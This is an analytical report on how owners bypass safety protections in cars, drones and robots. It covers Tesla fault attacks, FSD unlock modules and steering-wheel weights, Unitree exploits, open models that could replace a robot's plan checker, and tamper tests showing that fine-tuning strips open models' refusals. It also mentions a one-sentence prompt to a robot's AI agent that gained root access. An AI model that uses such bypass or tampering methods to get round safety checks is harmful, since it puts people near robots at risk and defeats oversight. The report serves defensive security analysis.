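In newer Teslas, the computer behind the central screen has an AMD processor. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) attacked this computer as an "insider", someone who already has the car and wants to change what it can do. They praise Tesla's boot security. In 2014, Tesla's cars had fixed passwords and no code signing. By 2023, each stage of the start-up verified the next, and a hash tree protected the root file system.

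The researchers used a voltage fault to defeat the first check in this chain. AMD's security processor then accepted their key instead of AMD's own, and they could alter everything that loaded afterwards. With root access, they switched on the rear seat heaters, which Tesla had installed but locked in software.

Their root access lasted only until the next restart, but the heater setting survived because a separate computer, called the gateway, stores the car's configuration. If a robot's main computer is allowed to write the safety settings, its owner might likewise need only one successful fault to change them permanently.

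Tesla has closed this route for the heaters. Since software release 2022.44, the gateway has accepted a change to that setting only with a valid signature, so an owner with root access to the screen computer would also need a flaw in the gateway. This is good evidence for keeping a robot's safety settings on a separate processor that verifies signatures itself.

The same voltage fault exposed the secrets in the processor's firmware TPM, including the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers. If a robot's firmware TPM had this weakness, its owner could extract the attestation key and sign false reports.

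None of this removed a driving-safety function. According to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, the researchers thought the attack might also unlock Tesla's more advanced driver assistance, but said testing this would take more work.

#### Newer Autopilot computers

Members of the same group also attacked the later Autopilot computers, which use Tesla's own chips. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the announcement of a 2023 talk, explains that Tesla's protection blocks outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help crash investigators. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla’s autopilot mode* reports that the researchers bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools.

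Tesla introduced the next version, Hardware 4, in 2023. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, report that mostly the same attack works on it and that they met no new countermeasures. In a test on one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about 1 in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so a success took

206 ÷ 33 ≈ 6 seconds

on average.

The time each attempt takes matters as much as its odds of success. If the chip waited one second before each signature check, a driver would hardly notice, but the average time to a successful attack would rise from six seconds to about three and a half minutes. An attacker might be able to skip the delay with another fault, but would then need both faults to succeed in the same run.

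Kühnapfel and colleagues could extract the key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers and the key that encrypts the weights of the driving model. The chip's root keys appear safe, because a hardware unit uses them without passing them to software. A robot maker should store attestation keys this way, so that someone who takes over the boot process can't copy them.

### Owners who unlock self-driving

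Tesla sells a more capable form of driver assistance called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which still requires the driver to pay attention. Many countries have not approved it. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*, from April 2026, describes modules costing about €500 that owners plug into the car's CAN bus to turn on FSD anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, this works because Tesla puts the same computer in every car, whether or not local authorities have approved FSD.

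The buyers don't need to defeat secure boot. Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) explains that such devices typically send false hardware signals on the bus. A signed program that accepts an unauthenticated message can therefore unlock the feature with its code unchanged. An owner could exploit the same weakness on the invented robot if the checker relied on an unsigned message to determine, for example, that the robot was in a disaster zone where looser rules applied.

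Many of these owners feel entitled to the feature. Electrek reports that some South Korean owners paid over $6,000 for FSD on cars that don't qualify for it there. The module costs less than a tenth of that.

Tesla's response resembles the attestation scheme described earlier. Tesla looked for signs of the devices in the cars' logs, then switched FSD off remotely. Like any refusal made online, this works only on cars that connect. Tesla told some owners in China that they had lost the feature permanently, but in August 2026 Basenor cited social media reports that Tesla was lifting some of the bans.

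South Korea also treats the practice as a crime. In October 2026, Seoul police booked 80 people and seized 21 devices, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode*. One suspect built his own device from information on GitHub. The suspects also shared advice on how to stop the car from recording that FSD had been active, which suggests they feared detection. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $15,000.

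Police said that unlocked cars might misjudge driving conditions or do something the driver didn't intend. The owners wanted a feature, but they also bypassed the approval process meant to establish whether it is safe on local roads.

### Switching off driver monitoring

Some Tesla owners have deliberately removed a safety check. Autopilot warns drivers when it doesn't detect their hands on the steering wheel. In June 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered a company to stop selling Autopilot Buddy, a device that defeated this check. According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the company advertised it as a "nag reduction device".

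The Autopilot Buddy was a weight that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel and imitated the pull of a hand. It did not change the car's software, signatures or wiring, and using it took no technical skill. Holding a photograph in front of a robot's camera is the same kind of attack.

Electrek says devices that suppress the warnings are arguably more dangerous than the ones that unlock FSD. It also accuses Tesla of a double standard for promoting videos by an FSD enthusiast who was apparently using such a device.

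Tesla itself had a hidden configuration, called "Elon mode", that reduces or eliminates the warnings. The Berliner reported that the Berlin researchers had confirmed it exists. NHTSA (2023) wrote in an order to Tesla that owners might be able to change the monitoring settings and then drive for long periods without a prompt to touch the wheel.

A robot maker may want a similar setting for tests or demonstrations. If the software that customers receive includes it, an owner can disable the checker by finding and changing one value, which is much easier than breaking a boot ROM. The maker should leave the setting out of customer releases. An assessor should ask for a list of every setting that weakens the checker, including the ones the maker uses internally.

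### DJI's flight limits

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, has long put flight limits in its drones' software. Its drones would not take off in certain zones around airports and other sensitive sites, or climb more than 500 metres above their starting point. By 2017, owners were sharing ways to remove these limits, and some companies were selling modifications. DJI tightened its firmware in response.

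The lock on these drones was itself a safety function, so every owner who removed it was deliberately removing a safety limit. Some had legitimate reasons, such as professional pilots who had official permission to film near an airport but could still find their drones locked, because that permission did not automatically unlock them.

In January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States and switched its app to showing warnings that the pilot can dismiss. DJI argued that the pilot bears final responsibility, in line with the principles of aviation regulation.

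A robot maker could remove its plan checker with an update in the same way. The update would have a valid signature, so secure boot would accept it and attestation would report an approved release. All the protections described so far work only if the company with the signing key wants to keep the checker.

### A secure boot chain on robot vacuums

Valetudo is free software that lets people use a robot vacuum without the maker's cloud service. To install it, an owner needs root access to the vacuum. According to the project's guide, *Dreame rooting and installation*, a debugging feature left in the firmware provides that access on several models from the Chinese company Dreame.

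Dreame later added secure boot to some models. The chip uses a permanent key to verify the bootloader, and the bootloader verifies the root file system. If an owner just changes a file, the vacuum no longer starts. The standard secure boot chain on a Jetson Orin doesn't verify the root file system.

Owners of these models can still install Valetudo because the project's installer defeats secure boot. Dreame's key is permanent, but the protection around it evidently has a flaw that the installer exploits.

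The project has also automated much of the work for newer models. An online service checks a value from the owner's vacuum to make sure that the installation won't ruin it, then builds the modified firmware. If the value is unfamiliar, the owner uploads more data, which the project's developer may have to examine personally. Owners still have to remove a cover, connect a small adapter board and follow a long guide, but they don't need to understand the boot chain. Secure boot probably made far more work for the developer than for any owner.

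The guide describes no change to the vacuum's safety functions, but root access would have been a good first step toward changing one if Valetudo's users had wanted to.

### Unitree's legged robots

Of these machines, Unitree's robots are the most like the invented robot. The company reserved low-level control of its four-legged Go1 for the more expensive educational version. In 2023, a post on a robotics forum, *Low Level hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs*, announced unofficial software that gives owners of the Air, Pro and Max versions the same control. The post calls the restriction an artificial "pay for play" limit.

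According to the post, the software bypasses an "encryptedCRC" method. A CRC is a checksum, and encrypting it should keep an unauthorised sender from producing a valid one. But if someone finds a way past the check that works on every Go1, other owners can download the resulting software. The tags proposed for the invented robot's motor commands avoid this problem only if each robot has its own key.

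Developers have good uses for low-level control, and it doesn't in itself remove a safety function. But it would bypass a plan checker, just as Unitree's official joint interface would.

#### Movements that Unitree had disabled

*Skynet Starter Kit*, presented by Qu, Xu and Xiao in December 2025, describes a broader attack on Unitree's robots. Unitree had disabled some advanced movements on consumer models such as the G1 Air, a version of its humanoid, and scrambled the relevant programs to make them hard to read. The researchers decoded the programs and unlocked the movements by changing the code that determines what the robot may do.

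The abstract doesn't explain why Unitree had disabled the movements. The company may have considered them unsafe for consumers, or wanted to sell them as part of a more expensive model. The method would work equally well on a plan checker that runs as an ordinary program. An owner could alter the instruction that acts on the checker's verdict and leave the rest intact. Scrambling the program makes that instruction harder to find, but the robot would have to verify the program's signature to stop an altered version from running.

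Qu and colleagues also gained root access through the robot's AI agent, using a single spoken or written sentence. A plan checker wouldn't necessarily catch this, because the harmful action is a command to the computer rather than a movement. If the planner can run commands on the computer that holds the checker, someone could use a similar prompt to make it delete the checker.

#### Firmware that owners can alter

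Unitree encrypts its firmware updates, but NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, states that attackers can obtain the key material. As with the original Xbox, someone who has the key can package an altered version that the robot will accept. As of 26 February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products.

The entry adds that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge. That is reassuring to an owner who fears intruders, but not to the people around an owner who chooses to install firmware without the plan checker.

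#### Flaws that let strangers in

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models, the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots all used fixed encryption keys, which Makris had already published. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access, and one infected robot could infect others. NIST (2025) notes that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, which helps explain how one flaw could affect both four-legged robots and humanoids. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

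The news site Fakti.bg reported another Bluetooth flaw in 2026, this time in Unitree's G1 robot. The flaw gave an attacker root access to the movement-control computer, which Unitree normally closes to users. Unitree paid the researcher $5,000 and released initial updates.

Researchers described both flaws as dangers to owners, but an owner can exploit them too, since he is always within Bluetooth range, has the serial number and can try as often as he likes. On a robot with a plan checker, a wireless flaw like this would be a reusable attack that doesn't require opening the robot. Fixing flaws that strangers can exploit therefore also helps to protect the checker, as long as the fix arrives before the owner stops installing updates.

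An owner may break into a robot to make it more secure. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that people have to hack a Unitree robot to make it properly secure. He had also found that the robots sent data to servers in China without disclosure. Stopping this may require the same root access as removing a safety check.

### What the owners and researchers wanted

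| Case | Main motive | Did it remove a safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices against Tesla's hands-on-wheel warnings | Driving without reminders | Yes, on purpose |
| DJI flight limits | Flying higher or in blocked zones | Yes, on purpose |
| FSD in countries that have not approved it | Using an unavailable feature, which some had paid for | As a side effect, by avoiding safety approval |
| Low-level control of the Go1 | Avoiding the price of the educational version | Not the aim, but direct joint control could bypass a checker |
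| Disabled movements on the G1 Air | Research, and fuller control for owners | Unclear, because the reason for the restriction is unknown |
| Tesla's seat heaters | Research into locked features and repair | No |
| Tesla's Autopilot computers | Crash data, privacy and independent analysis | No |
| Valetudo on robot vacuums | Independence from the maker's cloud | None described |
| Magic Leap headset, which led to the Tegra X2 flaw | Keeping a device useful after a server shutdown | No |

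People set out to remove a safety function in two of the nine cases. Most of the effort went into features, repair, data and independence from the maker. The count can't be used to estimate the rate among robot owners in general, because these cases attracted attention, and someone who disables a safety check at home has no reason to announce it.

That is only partly good news for a plan checker, because a method of getting root access can be used for purposes other than those of the person who found it. Katze's work to save headsets from becoming waste produced an attack on Tesla's driving computers.

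Werling and colleagues conclude that locking hardware features in software gives people more reason to hack a device. A robot maker can reduce that incentive by keeping commercial restrictions out of the system that protects the checker. For example, if the maker charges extra for a faster walk, it could enforce the payment on its servers or sell a separate, faster model, so that owners who object to the price have less reason to attack the boot chain. Letting the robot work without a cloud account would remove another reason.

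In the two deliberate cases, Tesla's warnings and DJI's locked zones interrupted people during ordinary use, and some paid to stop the interruptions. A plan checker that wrongly refuses safe plans could also lead people to pay for a way around it.

### Plan checkers on robots for sale

The accounts of these vacuums, drones and legged robots describe no plan checker, so they can't show how long a protected one would withstand attack. They describe robots on sale with some of the protections, such as Dreame's chip key, but none with a signed checker, an isolated processor, authenticated motor commands and attestation together. A robot advertised as having secure boot may not have all of these.

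*SoK* scores three humanoid robots, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit, on their defences against 39 kinds of attack. The scores range from 39.9% to 79.5%. General security ratings like these don't settle the question either, because a robot could score well by protecting its network connections and still let its owner send commands straight to the joints.

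## Open models and replacement computers that never load the checker

Secure boot and attestation protect one set of programs on one computer. An owner who connects the robot's motors to a different computer doesn't have to break the boot chain, because the new computer never loads the checker. Someone who buys a robot without a lock doesn't even need to replace the computer. The appeal of these routes depends on what the owner can run instead of the maker's software, and by late 2026 he has many options.

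### Replacing the planner

The planner is the easiest part to replace, because it works mostly in text and doesn't depend on how the joints work. An open-weight language model can turn "wash the dishes" into a list of robot actions if its prompt describes the available actions.

At 4 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter open model Qwen3-32B takes up 16 GB, and Llama-3-70B takes up about 35 GB. Either would fit in the 64 GB of memory on the Jetson T4000, a robot computer that draws 40 to 70 watts (Storyboard18, *Nvidia lays out full-stack push to become the Android of general-purpose robotics*, 2026). Both models are fairly old by now. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

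### Models that output movements

On the invented robot, the balance computer turns a language model's plan into movement for simple actions such as walking to the table. For work with the hands, an owner can download a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, was an early open example in 2024. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing such models, also mentions SmolVLA, a compact model designed to be cheap to train and run.

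Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has released the weights of its π₀ model, versions tuned for a few widely available robot arms, and the code for further tuning. Its successor, π₀.₅, has about 4 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, running a model takes a graphics card with more than 8 GB of memory, light tuning more than 22.5 GB and full tuning more than 70 GB. A good gaming PC can therefore run a model and tune it lightly, but not fully.

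Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* shows how to run π₀.₅ on the Jetson Thor, an NVIDIA robot computer with up to 128 GB of memory. Anyone can download the weights without an account. With compressed weights, the model takes about 49 milliseconds to produce the next ten steps of an arm's movement, down from 132. The guide also describes how to run the model on a separate computer that robots query over a network, so the replacement computer doesn't have to fit inside the robot.

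Newer models, which their developers call world action models, predict video of what will happen next together with the movements that would cause it. In November 2026, the AI video company Runway released one with 27 billion parameters. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) says that it runs on a Jetson Thor or a high-end gaming card, and that the licence allows commercial use and modification. Xiaomi had released its own robot model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

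NVIDIA also presented GR00T 2 that November. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained it mostly on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that people wore at work, plus 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of the human video, which other developers can use to train their own models. A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs inside a humanoid and takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on a Jetson Thor.

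| Model | Parameters | Licence | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 450 million | Apache 2.0 | Consumer graphics card |
| π₀.₅ | About 4 billion | The same as Physical Intelligence's openpi software | Graphics card with more than 8 GB, or Jetson Thor |
| Praxis-1 | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 | High-end gaming card, or Jetson Thor |
| GR00T 2 Turbo | Fewer than the full GR00T 2 | Unannounced in mid-November 2026 | Jetson Thor |

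NVIDIA promised the GR00T 2 weights for December 2026. In *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (2026), Maldonado noted that NVIDIA had not yet stated a licence for them. An earlier model in the series, GR00T N1.7, already comes with a commercial licence, according to NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS*. A licence matters to a company that wants to sell unlocked robots, but it probably won't deter someone removing a safety checker at home.

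### How the open models compare with closed ones

Runway reports success rates of 46.2% for Praxis-1 and 28.0% for π₀.₅ on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated robot tasks from NVIDIA. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports 74.8% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. But Astra took 18.56 seconds per inference, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo takes on a Jetson. A robot with that delay can still clear a table but can't react when a cup starts to slip.

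Simulated results don't show how well a model handles real objects, and all the newly audited results in *RoboSeed* are simulated too. Ma and colleagues add that their measurements of what the models need to run on a robot are still incomplete.

In NVIDIA's own tests on real robots, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time on 50 tasks it had not practised, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total, and the extra training took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. According to TechRepublic, as relayed by Infobae, NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% doesn't apply to every task an owner might pick. The humanoid also failed more than half the time when it had to wipe up a liquid with a towel under its foot.

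Combining a reasoning model with an action model works better than using the action model alone. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes tests in which a reasoning model divided the assembly of a toy into steps and the action model, GR00T 2, carried them out. The pair succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, depending on the toy, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone.

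An owner who replaces the maker's software will therefore probably get a less capable robot for now, though he can improve it at the tasks he cares about. The less capable robot isn't necessarily safer, because a robot that fails half its tasks may drop a knife during one of them, and it no longer has a checker that would have stopped it from carrying the knife.

### Robots with no lock to break

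In mid-2026, NVIDIA announced an open reference design for humanoid research. It combines a Unitree H2 Plus body with five-fingered hands, a Jetson Thor and NVIDIA's open models. IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026) describes the robot as nearly six feet tall and 150 pounds (about 68 kg), with arms rated to carry 7 kg. The remote control has an emergency stop. Researchers can run their own software on the robot, so they can choose not to install a plan checker.

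Prices for open designs vary widely. In 2025, the University of California, Berkeley published the design for Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a small 3D-printed humanoid that costs under $5,000 in parts. Reachy 2, an open-source robot with two arms, sold for about $70,000 that year. Berkeley Humanoid Lite is too small and weak to do most of what worries people about humanoids. As strong open robots get cheaper, fewer people will need to unlock a protected one.

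### What the replacement computer still lacks

A model that controls one robot well can't simply take over another. GR00T 2 shares most of its parameters across different robots but uses small additional modules to turn its plan into motor commands for each one. 易 notes that it also needs general movement data from the target robot. NVIDIA's training data included the Unitree G1, so an owner of that humanoid starts with an advantage over the owner of an unusual robot. Physical Intelligence built π₀ for its own robots, and RepoPilot, an automated summary of the project's documentation, repeats the warning that the model may not work on others.

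These action models also don't keep a humanoid upright. A balance loop that runs 1,000 times a second repeats 49 times while π₀.₅ computes one set of movements. Feng and colleagues' four-layer scheme places such models in the decision layer, two layers above the motors and sensors. An owner who replaces only the main computer can keep the balance computer, including its walking software and calibration, if the balance computer accepts commands from the new computer.

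If a robot's balance computer and motors accept any well-formed command, replacing the original computer takes only a new computer and some programming. Once one owner has written the program, others can download it. If the robot authenticates motor commands, the owner must also extract the keys from his own robot or replace every motor controller. If a generic controller costs $150 and takes an hour to fit and calibrate, replacing all 29 would cost $4,350 and take 29 hours, and he would then need new balance software too. Most owners would give up at this point, but authentication makes no difference to someone who bought an open robot.

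The owner of a converted robot probably loses the warranty and may have trouble getting spare parts, especially if new controllers require the maker's approval. Powering an extra computer is less of an obstacle. The reference humanoid's 972-watt-hour battery lasts about three hours at an average draw of 324 watts, and a 70-watt computer would shorten that to about two and a half hours.

### Encrypting the maker's model

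A maker can make removal less attractive by tying the best planner to the checker. The maker encrypts the planner's weights with a random key *K* and puts only the encrypted file on the robot. The robot then gets *K* in three steps:

1. The robot sends the maker's server an attestation report and a public key. The matching private key stays inside the robot's trusted execution environment.
2. The server checks that the report lists the expected checker. If it does, the server encrypts *K* with the robot's public key and sends it back.
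3. The trusted execution environment recovers *K* and decrypts the weights.

A replacement computer can't produce the right attestation report, so it can't use the maker's planner file. An owner can still remove the checker, but he loses the planner too. Unlike refusing updates, this takes away something he probably uses every day.

Giving each robot its own encryption key doesn't limit the damage from a leak, because every robot decrypts the same weights. If one skilled owner among 100,000 copies the decrypted weights from memory and posts them online, all the others can download them. The planner also has to run on the GPU, which is hard to isolate from the rest of the software. Tesla already encrypts the weights of its driving model, and the researchers who attacked its Hardware 4 computer could extract the key.

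Encryption also works only while the maker's model is clearly better than the free ones. If the maker's planner completes 75% of household jobs and an open one 46%, as in the RoboLab results, many owners would keep the checker to keep the planner. If the open model catches up, or owners can train it for their few favourite jobs in half an hour each, they lose little by switching to it.

### Open weights that resist retraining

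The other proposal is to build the protection into open models, so that they keep refusing harmful requests even after someone fine-tunes them (retrains them on new examples). Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can stop a model from refusing.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight language models, including five with special defences, against nine ways of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a specific and convincing answer. They counted tampering as successful only if the model stayed useful, meaning that its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%.

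Every model failed, with a worst score above 0.74. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. With only 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86.

The defences made little difference, as these versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct show:

| Defence | Worst harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | About 0.45 |
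| CRL, which trains the model to separate harmful from harmless content internally | 0.87 | About 0.45 |
| TAR, which simulates tampering during training | 0.76 | About 0.18 |

TAR had the largest effect, but it ruined the model. Random guessing on MMLU-Pro scores about 0.1. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of TAR's drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. After tuning against that attack, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might keep an owner from accidentally weakening a planner's refusals while fine-tuning it for harmless chores. Against the full attack, even the tuned defences left harmfulness scores of 0.82 or higher.

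Few developers seem to test how well a model resists tampering before they release it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

These tests cover written answers, but getting a robot to refuse harmful instructions is harder. A language model has no reason to refuse "Take the knife from the kitchen to the bedroom" unless it knows who is in the bedroom and why the owner wants the knife there. An action model trained on demonstrations of people working may never have learned to refuse anything. Even a perfectly tamper-resistant planner would therefore replace only part of what a plan checker does.

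Neither proposal affects a model that is already public. Encryption works only if the maker controls every readable copy, and thousands of people may have π₀.₅ on their disks. Tamper resistance has to be built into the weights before release. A developer can publish a better-protected version later, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

### The easiest route determines the result

The following example is invented, including all its percentages. A maker has sold 100,000 robots, and 2% of the owners, or 2,000 people, want the checker gone. They have three possible routes:

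- A free software tool, which 80% of the 2,000 would use. That makes 1,600 robots without a checker.
- Soldering on the main board, which 5% would do. That makes 100.
- A replacement computer, which 10% would buy. That makes 200.

These groups may overlap. The total is 1,600 if everyone willing to solder or buy a computer would also use the free tool, and 1,900 if the groups don't overlap at all. The last column of the table gives both limits.

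| What the maker does | Software tool | Soldering | Replacement computer | Robots without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,600 | 100 | 200 | 1,600–1,900 |
| Hardens both hardware routes but leaves the software flaw | 1,600 | 10 | 20 | 1,600–1,630 |
| Fixes the software flaw | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200–300 |
| Fixes the flaw and hardens the main board | 0 | 10 | 200 | 200–210 |
| Fixes the flaw and authenticates motor commands | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100–120 |
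| Does all three | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20–30 |

Fixing the software flaw has by far the largest effect. After that, an expensive defence against soldering may achieve nothing, because an owner who can't bypass the checker by soldering can buy a replacement computer that doesn't load it. The money is better spent on securing the motor commands until replacing the computer is harder than soldering.

The order can change after the sale if a company starts selling a ready-made computer that plugs into the joint bus. If 40% of the 2,000 bought one, as they might, 800 robots would have no checker even if the main board were unbreakable. Authenticated motor commands could prevent this if the robots already have them, but the maker would struggle to add them to robots it has sold.

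A lock cannot stop owners from selling their robot and buying an open one. If 5% of the 2,000 would do this, 100 people will have a robot without a checker whatever the maker does. Once the maker has done everything in the last row, this group is several times larger than the 20 to 30 who defeat the lock.

The share of owners who want removal, set at 2%, is the least certain number in the example. Cases from cars and drones show that owners do remove safety limits, but not how many consider it. The comparison between routes doesn't depend on this number, because changing it scales every figure in the table equally. At 0.5%, each figure falls to a quarter, and at 10%, each is five times as large.

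### Casual and determined owners

The lock is still useful when open models are available. In the example, 98,000 owners never wanted to remove the checker, and it protects them from strangers who try to mislead the planner and from the planner's own mistakes. Of the other 2,000, at least 1,300 would remove it with a free tool but wouldn't solder or buy a computer, so the lock keeps the checker on their robots.

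The lock also makes it clearer who is responsible after an accident. If anyone can switch the checker off in a menu, an owner can plausibly claim that he did it by mistake or that somebody else did it. That claim is harder to make about a replacement computer wired to the joint bus. The maker can show that the robot left the factory with a working checker and that removing it took deliberate effort. An insurer or a court would probably care about that, though it wouldn't have protected the person who was hurt.

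But the number of checkers removed is a poor measure of how much harm a fix prevents. Suppose ten of the 2,000 owners want to use their robot to hurt someone, and the rest are tired of its refusals. The ten are probably more willing than the others to spend money and time. If all ten buy a replacement computer or an open robot, fixing the software flaw keeps the checker on more than a thousand robots but stops none of the ten. The fix would still prevent some of the accidents the other owners would have caused.
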